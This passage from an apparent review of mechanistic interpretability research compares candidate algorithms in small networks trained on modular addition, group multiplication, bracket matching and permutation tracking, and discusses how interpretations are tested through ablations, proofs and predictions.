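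They turned these contrasts into two measurements. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in Pizza. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. Pizza averages the inputs, which treats them alike, so it should score close to 100 per cent. In Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37 per cent and the ordinary one 33.36 per cent.

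How well a formula fits the logits is a poorer guide to the algorithm. With the fixed-attention network reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that even for artificial, noise-free scores, each formula explains 81 per cent of the variance produced by the other. This overlap follows from the extra |cos| factor in the Pizza formula. For a large modulus, it equals the square of the average of |cos|, divided by the average of cos², which is 8/π², or about 0.81. The Clock formula would therefore score about 81 per cent even on a perfect Pizza network, so Nanda and colleagues' 95 per cent still favours Clock, but by much less than it first seems.

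Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the change came at a higher share in wider networks. Some networks may combine the two, with Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

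### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, such as 15 = 3 × 5, then a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify it modulo 15. Take 8 + 11 modulo 15. Dividing each number by 3 leaves 2 and 2, which add to 1 modulo 3, so the answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Dividing each by 5 leaves 3 and 1, which add to 4, so the answer is 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder.

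The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. Take a neuron that follows a cosine wave with frequency 11 modulo 67. Since 6 × 11 is 66, a step of 6 takes the wave through almost one full cycle. The neuron's value is 1 at the number 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.89 at 30. It behaves almost as if it depended only on the remainder after division by 6, though the match gets worse with each step. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset like this one, and adding the scores from several frequencies picks out the one number that belongs to all of them.

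They also prove how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. With n for the modulus, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Six frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score when n is 113, and 13 are enough when n is a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in MLPs and in transformers with fixed or ordinary attention.

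Two other results support the account. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and replacing it with that sum left accuracy at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. With a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, as the theory suggests. The descriptions of Clock and Pizza give no reason to expect this. McCracken and colleagues don't know why MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding (a trainable vector for each number) use about n/2 frequencies, far more than they need.

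In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that networks learn Clock at all. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and looked at the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. The paper concludes that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A third kind of network, an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side, kept their angles separate, so the inputs to its neurons formed a torus (a doughnut shape). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the disc as a flattened torus and argue that all these networks use the same map from a torus to a circle.

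Their own measurements suggest that some difference remains. The statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. For comparison, the distance between an MLP that adds its two inputs and one that receives them side by side was about 1.3 for each measure. Neither measure correctly separates every network, but the two groups of transformers still differ clearly in gradient symmetricity.

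High distance irrelevance is not enough to identify Clock either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than Zhong and colleagues' Clock example. These scores rule out Pizza for those networks, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' torus networks also score high.

Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that is the same whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. By that standard, Clock and Pizza are implementations of the same algorithm. But the difference between them determines which sums a network is likely to get wrong if it loses some of its circles. The broader description can't predict those errors, though it does predict how many frequencies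 a network will need. Because it rules out fewer networks, its success with both kinds is weaker evidence about either one.

The choice of coordinates can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, unlike those trained to add. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to how those researchers ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. Ordering the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the apparent difference between the algorithms disappears. In other cases the algorithms do differ. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about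 hours, days and months by ordinary base-10 addition, and only then converts the sum to the right cycle.

### Group multiplication: the same evidence for two accounts

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements in which every element has an inverse. Another example is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other and, unlike in modular addition, the order can change the result.

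*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks handle every group in the same way, using the group's representations. A representation assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes Clock a special case. In their account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The candidate's score is the trace of the final product (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c is correct.

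For the card shuffles, they found support for the algorithm in every part of the network. The embeddings lay almost entirely in the directions of two representations. The scores predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. They recovered the matrix of the combined shuffle almost exactly from the MLP's activations, and removing the directions that encoded this matrix in the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Similar measurements in networks trained on six other groups also fitted the algorithm.

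Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test where particular cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place k, and the second moves the card in place j to place 1. If j and k are equal, the card that began in place 5 ends in place 1. All shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. A neuron can check whether j equals k by adding two numbers. The second shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5, and the first contributes the same numbers with the opposite sign as k goes from 1 to 5. They cancel only when j equals k. If j is 2 and k is 4, for example, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires. A ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons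 with the signs reversed. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the whole shuffle without multiplying matrices.

The 25 test results can also explain why the earlier evidence fitted Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. They can be written as a grid, with a 1 wherever a card moves from one place to another and a 0 elsewhere. This grid is a matrix for the combined shuffle, and subtracting 1/5 from every entry gives the larger of Chughtai and colleagues' two representations. Researchers would therefore expect to recover that matrix from the activations even if the network had never multiplied two matrices. The predicted scores agree too, because the trace is the number of cards that the correct answer and the candidate put in the same place, minus one. Removing those directions would remove the answer under either account. Chughtai and colleagues had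 shown that the network matched their algorithm, but they had no rival algorithm that would have failed the same tests.

Stander and colleagues looked for results that would distinguish the two accounts. In 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, most neurons received almost exactly the same input from every shuffle in a coset, which the matrix account does not predict. They also replaced each ReLU with an absolute value. If all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel, this should help, because a negative sum then also counts as a mismatch. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. An improvement is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, since almost any account predicts that removing important parts will do harm.

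McCracken and colleagues count this as support for their view, since approximate cosets include exact ones. They conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their evidence so far comes only from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on shuffles, and they did not test the many groups in between.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

If two explanations both fit the measurements, we can also compare them by how high an accuracy we can prove with each. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should give a guarantee nearly as high with much less calculation, because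 it shows which cases can be treated together.

They tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers by attending most to the largest and copying it. Checking every input took about 140 trillion operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent. A proof that used the separate roles of the network's parts took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3 per cent. One that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million and guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The guarantee weakens because a proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would do the most harm. Small errors in different parts can then add up until the guarantee is worthless, even if they rarely matter in practice.

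Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the card-shuffling dispute. They first found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, just as turning a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its corners. For five cards, the set can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. Both accounts seemed right because the matrices belong to the representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified, and tracking where each vector goes amounts to tracking Stander and colleagues' cosets.

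Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds all the others. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. This takes less computation than testing every input because the ideal network is symmetric, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Because the program checks the explanation against the weights, a wrong explanation can lower the accuracy it guarantees but cannot make the guarantee false.

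The program ran three times faster than testing every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations. This is good evidence that their explanation captures more of those networks' structure, but weaker evidence against the earlier ones, since someone might find a better proof based on cosets alone. The other 55 per cent of the networks may work differently, or the new explanation may be right but incomplete, or the worst-case assumptions may be too pessimistic.

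*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Compact proofs have also worked for modular addition. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yip and others, who treated the ReLU units as approximating an integral and used this to compute a bound on a network's error in time proportional to its number of weights.

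## Bracket matching: two rules that agree on the training data

In bracket matching, two rules agree on all the training strings but disagree on others, so researchers can look inside a network, predict which rule it follows, and check the prediction on new strings. This test isn't possible for two networks that add every pair of numbers correctly modulo 113, because they give the same answers even if they use different algorithms.

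Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are

Counting: true if o(n) = c(n)

Nesting: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

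The second condition means that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. If the task is to check that parentheses match, nesting is the intended rule and counting is a shortcut. They disagree on the string "())(":

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

There are two of each symbol, so the counting rule gives true. At position 3, two parentheses have closed but only one has opened, so the nesting rule gives false.

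The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols. Half were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so both rules labelled every string correctly. The 1,000 out-of-distribution test strings all had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested. Li and colleagues scored the networks by the nesting rule, so a network that counts gets 0 per cent and one that checks nesting gets 100.

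They trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay (including none). Each of the 18 combinations had 15 networks, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 got at least 99 per cent of ordinary held-out strings right.

### Three groups of networks

On the new strings, the networks' answers formed three clusters. Networks in one cluster counted brackets, 66 of them perfectly. Those in another mostly followed the nesting rule, though only three rejected every test string and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Li and colleagues see the clusters as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. That fits the counting networks better than the nesting ones, most of which only approximate their rule. The three-layer networks' scores also spanned almost the whole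 range.

The 18 networks in the third cluster labelled a string true if it began with "(" and false if it began with ")", a rule that nobody had designed the data to allow. They scored about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the unfamiliar test strings begin with ")". They must have used a different rule on familiar strings. This one would have scored only about 75 per cent there, because every nested string begins with "(" but so do about half of the unequal ones.

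Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a vestigial circuit, which helps early in training and remains after the network no longer needs it. They propose that the network learns to suppress this circuit on familiar strings but not on others. The 18 networks all had one layer and no weight decay, and made up 60 per cent of such networks. All the one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had scored about 55 per cent earlier in training, and nearly all the networks with that score at the saved checkpoints were judging strings by the first symbol. This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, when weight decay removes memorised answers. But Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

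Depth had the largest effect on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks learned either rule. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two, so weight decay doesn't simply favour one rule for being simpler. The number of heads made no significant difference. Chance had a large effect, as it did in McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

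### Predicting the rule from attention

A network gives its label at the end-of-string token, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributes its attention from that token. They call a symbol a violation if o(j) < c(j) at its position. A head tracks violations in a string if some cutoff in attention weight separates the violations from the other symbols. In "())(", for example, attention weights of 0.1, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.1 qualify, because the third symbol is the only violation and gets the most attention. A head that gives the violations the least attention also qualifies. A hierarchical head tracks violations in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

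Li and colleagues could identify these heads without using any of the new test strings. Properly nested strings contain no violations, so the evidence came from strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network that counts can label those strings from the totals alone, without marking where the violations are, so a head that marks them is a reasonable sign that the network represents nesting.

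Hierarchical heads were of two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations when the last symbol is a violation, and to the other symbols when it isn't. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had only violation-detecting heads and 8 per cent had both.

The prediction was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule, defined as scoring above 50 per cent on the new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head did so, but only 68 per cent of the networks that followed the rule had one. The 96 per cent is weaker evidence for two-layer networks, because most of them lean towards nesting anyway. A fairer comparison is between networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every such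 group with mixed results, the median score of the networks without hierarchical heads was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with them.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other ways to predict the rule. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column covers networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the networks used to fit the predictor had.

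| Predictor | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, knowing how a network was trained is a better guide to which rule it learned than looking at its attention patterns, partly because one-layer networks never learn nesting. For new settings, the training details are almost useless, but the attention patterns still help.

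The five statistics in the second row, which include the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, don't refer to nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Attention clearly differs between networks that count and networks that nest, but the predictions alone don't show that hierarchy is the right description of the difference. One advantage of the heads is that their definition comes from the nesting rule itself, whereas the statistics are useful only after someone has fitted a predictor to networks whose behaviour is already known.

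### When removing a head strengthens the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disrupting them should make a network follow it less often. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The researchers saw the same contrast when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern and, to a lesser degree, when they made one head's attention uniform at a time. Sign-matching heads therefore make a network less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though their presence predicts that it will.

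Ablating the two types of head has opposite effects only when the heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When they are classified on ordinary strings, as they were for the predictions, ablating either type tends to weaken nesting. This difference may arise because a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings favour violations on the new ones. The heads used for the original predictions are therefore not exactly the heads that oppose the rule. But heads classified on the new strings also predict nesting, with 94 per cent of flagged networks following it, so the conflict between prediction and ablation remains.

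Li and colleagues don't know why sign-matching heads develop. Weight decay makes them more common, so they are unlikely to be vestigial. They may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The same ablation barely affected ordinary strings, where accuracy fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter. The effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24, but nearly all the effects on ordinary strings were close to zero, so they had little variation that could correlate with anything. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. Another possible explanation is that a network that can no longer check nesting falls back on counting, which would not reduce its accuracy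 on ordinary strings because both rules label them correctly.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues studied only brackets in the first version of their paper, from July 2025, and added a second task in a later revision. In the second task, 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and these are the same word in all the training sentences. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

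Here, models were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on new sentences if they had a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of ordinary sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 per cent of those 59 followed the rule. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85 per cent had such a head.

These percentages mean that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent when predicting from the heads. The heads are still informative, since only about 8 of the 20 models without one followed the rule, but the 76 per cent figure greatly overstates how much they add.

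The correlation is real, but ordinary sentences cannot show that the heads detect the main clause. The main auxiliary in these sentences is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would meet the same criterion. The bracket heads mark something that a counting network doesn't need, whereas both question rules need the word that the question heads attend to.

Ablating the heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, and every model still had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences. So the reversal seen in the bracket networks did not occur in this task. The heads predict which rule a model follows, but there is no sign that the model depends on them to follow it.

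### Prediction or causation as the standard

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts what a network does with unseen inputs, even if the components it describes don't cause the behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to differences in the effect of painkillers. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), used bracket-matching networks to dispute the idea that only interventions can explain behaviour.

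Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a strong argument against relying on attention patterns in particular. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with several bracket types, such as "[()]". A matched pair doesn't affect which closing bracket must come next. They proved that, if the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, a network can be right at every length only if the contributions of each matched pair cancel out in the second layer. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every earlier token equal weight. Networks restricted to equal weights reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

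Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns, even though all the networks were at least 97 per cent accurate. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on the same string was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can have an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions, so researchers cannot identify the algorithm by examining one matrix alone.

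This is compatible with the bracket predictions, because a pattern can be common among networks that follow a rule without being necessary for it. Of the nesting networks, 32 per cent had no hierarchical heads. Wen and colleagues also found that networks in which matched pairs cancelled more completely did better on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Training networks to improve the cancellation raised their accuracy. Unlike a single head's attention, the degree of cancellation depends on how several parts of the network work together.

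*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the best evidence for causal methods. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be wrong after changes such as rephrasing or translating the prompt. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. The algorithm compares the price with each bound and then combines the results.

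Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, first finds where the model stores these intermediate results. It then copies the stored value from a new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model answers correctly. If those runs give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. An alternative is to train a probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, whether or not the model uses them. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, where guessing scores 0.5. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 altered tasks.

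But some early-layer features that played a causal role, passing the swap test for causal abstraction almost perfectly, were poor predictors of whether an answer was right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those features whether or not it makes a mistake. The method also needs at least a partial description of the algorithm in advance. For multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the only known structure is the choice of an option, and the method predicted correctness on ordinary questions little or no better than the model's own confidence did.

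Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each one follows, while Huang and colleagues predicted individual mistakes by a single model. A correlation across hundreds of networks can be useful even if nobody knows its cause, because researchers can measure how often it fails. Someone with a single large model usually has no comparable population to check. They need another reason to expect an internal feature to remain a reliable predictor on new inputs, such as evidence that the model uses that feature.

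Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend the causal standard but argue that an ablation supports only limited claims. If changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the change has an effect under the conditions tested, but the activation may not be the model's whole refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of prompt. The bracket ablations illustrate this limit, since they had little effect on ordinary strings and larger effects on new ones.

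Interest in judging interpretations by their predictions has grown. In *rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use the overlap between circuits to predict accuracy in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. But this standard is hard to meet when the comparison is fair. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

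### Choosing the rule through the training data

If researchers understand why a network learns one rule and not the other, they should be able to change which one it learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to do this by changing only the training strings, using only strings on which both rules agree.

Their method uses the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. Then

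λ = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε approaches 0.

If λ is 3, for example, halving the permitted extra loss reduces the volume to an eighth. In Bayesian theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ becomes more probable as the data grow. With n examples, it is favored by a factor of roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training also tends toward solutions with lower λ, but this has not been proved.

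They then estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for the two rules. Call these effects χ(counting) and χ(nesting). Under simplifying assumptions, the best way to favour nesting is to change each string's weight in proportion to

χ(counting) − χ(nesting).

This gives more weight to strings that make counting a more tightly constrained solution than nesting. To favour counting, the sign is reversed.

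Wang and Murfet used some of Li and colleagues' networks and found large differences on two recognisable types of string. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have totals that differ by two, and closed parentheses outnumber opened ones for at least as many steps as opened outnumber closed. Both rules label all these strings false. The two types might matter because, although the totals differ by two in both examples, closed parentheses outnumber opened ones only at the last two symbols of the first example but at every symbol of the second. The first type should therefore be harder than the second for a network that checks nesting.

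Wang and Murfet replaced many of the original false strings with either almost nested or almost equal strings, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. On the original data, some networks learned to count and others learned to check nesting, and the average score on the new test strings was 31 per cent. With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4 per cent. With the almost equal strings, the average rose to 49.7 per cent.

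Training data can therefore select the counting rule reliably, at least in these small networks, but the nesting rule only some of the time. Counting also won for the predicted reason, since the almost nested strings raised λ for nesting networks and hardly changed it for counting ones. Wang and Murfet predicted that the almost equal strings would raise λ for counting networks, but the strings lowered it for both kinds, and more for nesting. The change worked in the intended direction, but not for the reason they predicted. They suggest that it was too large for a method that assumes very small changes. They compared the results with those from the original data, which doesn't show how much an equally large but arbitrary change to the strings would have shifted them.

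## Tracking permutations: an algorithm that contains a heuristic

A network can use an easily computed partial rule as one step of a procedure that gives exact answers, whereas in the bracket networks the intended rule and the shortcut were alternatives. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a long series of rearrangements. They described four algorithms the models might use, worked out what traces each would leave in a network's activations, and looked for those traces.

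Permutations are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, like the card shuffles in group multiplication. Starting from the order ABCDE, one permutation swaps the objects in places 1 and 4, giving DBCAE. A second moves the object in place 3 to place 5 and shifts the objects in places 4 and 5 one place to the left, giving DBAEC. Composing the two gives a single permutation that takes ABCDE straight to DBAEC. The models read a sequence of permutations and, after each one, had to give the state, the order produced by all the permutations so far.

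A permutation is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps of two objects. The first one above is a single swap, so it is odd. The second takes two swaps, so it is even. Together they take three, so the state DBAEC is odd. This property is called the state's parity, and finding it requires only counting the odd permutations in the sequence, regardless of their order. Knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements.

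The task represents state tracking in general because a 1986 result by Barrington implies that many other problems can be converted into tracking permutations of five or more objects. One such problem is simulating a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states, whose current state and input determine its next state). Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text.

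### Four candidate algorithms

The sequential algorithm composes one permutation per layer, from left to right, so 100 permutations take 99 layers. The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. It works for three objects because a network can recover the state from two running counts, one of swaps and one of rotations.

The associative algorithm uses the fact that grouping doesn't matter when composing permutations, so abcd = (ab)(cd). Each layer joins neighbouring stretches of the sequence, which doubles their length. The table shows this for eight permutations. Each entry lists the permutations whose product is held at that position. The odd-numbered positions work the same way.

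| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 |

In layer 3, for example, position 8 combines its own product of permutations 5 to 8 with the product of 1 to 4 from position 4. A hundred permutations take seven layers, because seven layers can combine up to 2⁷, or 128, permutations. This procedure is called an associative scan.

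The parity-associative algorithm first uses a few early layers to find the parity of every state by counting odd permutations. A scan then determines the rest of each state. With five objects, this means picking one of the 60 orders with that parity.

Liu, Ash and colleagues had already proved that such shallow solutions exist in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). A transformer can simulate T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T, and for some automata a fixed number of layers is enough for any T. For example, one layer can compute parity if an attention head weights every position equally to count the 1s and the MLP converts that count into odd or even.

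Liu and colleagues used a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to find out which automata allow a fixed depth. The theorem shows how to break automata into simple parts, much as numbers can be factored into primes. A fixed depth is enough if the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset. Permutations of five objects need another kind of part. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track them over sequences of every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different, are the same.

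Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 steps. The best of 20 runs was over 99 per cent accurate for every automaton, including the one that tracks permutations of five objects. The researchers did not claim that the networks used the constructions in their proofs, so how the networks worked remained an open question.

### What each algorithm should leave behind

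Li, Guo and Andreas's main test was prefix patching, which patches activations at one layer, at every position from the first up to a chosen one. The clean and corrupted sequences differ only in their first permutation, so the shortest prefix that restores the answer shows how far the relevant information about that permutation has moved along the sequence by that layer.

In the eight-step scan, this information starts at position 1 and reaches position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. After layer 2, restoring positions 1 to 3 should therefore have no effect, while restoring positions 1 to 4 should recover the answer completely. The required prefix grows by one position per layer in the sequential algorithm, but reaches the end of the sequence within a few layers in the parallel algorithm.

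For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on the parity of the corrupted permutation. If it matches the original's, the parity count is unaffected and the pattern looks like that of an ordinary scan. If it doesn't, the last position already holds the wrong parity by the middle layers, while the rest of the answer still depends on earlier positions, so restoring those positions corrects everything except the parity. Averaged over both cases, recovery in this region should be about half.

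Probes give a second set of predictions, here for sequences of 100 permutations.

| Algorithm | States readable after six layers | When parity becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 7 per cent | with the state or not at all |
| Parallel | all, if six layers are enough | within a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 64 per cent | with the state or not at all |
| Parity-associative | 64 per cent | at every position in an early layer |

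The four algorithms were not equally plausible even before the internal tests. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, so a sequential algorithm with one step per layer could get only the first 13 states right. Accurate answers near the 100th position rule out that algorithm without any patching. Liu and colleagues' result also counts against a parallel algorithm for five objects, but only as a method that works for sequences of every length. The internal tests were therefore most useful for detecting a separate parity step and, with three objects, for distinguishing a scan from the parallel algorithm.

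### Two mechanisms in trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five, and trained on 90% of each set. The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. As with the bracket networks, which algorithm a network learned could depend on chance, since changing the order of the training data was enough to change it.

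The parity-associative models behaved as predicted when the sequence pairs were separated by parity. If both sequences in a pair had the same parity, the models showed the doubling pattern. If the parities differed, the models determined the parity at around layers 3 to 5, and restoring the prefix in later layers produced answers with the wrong parity. The associative models showed the doubling pattern for both kinds of pair.

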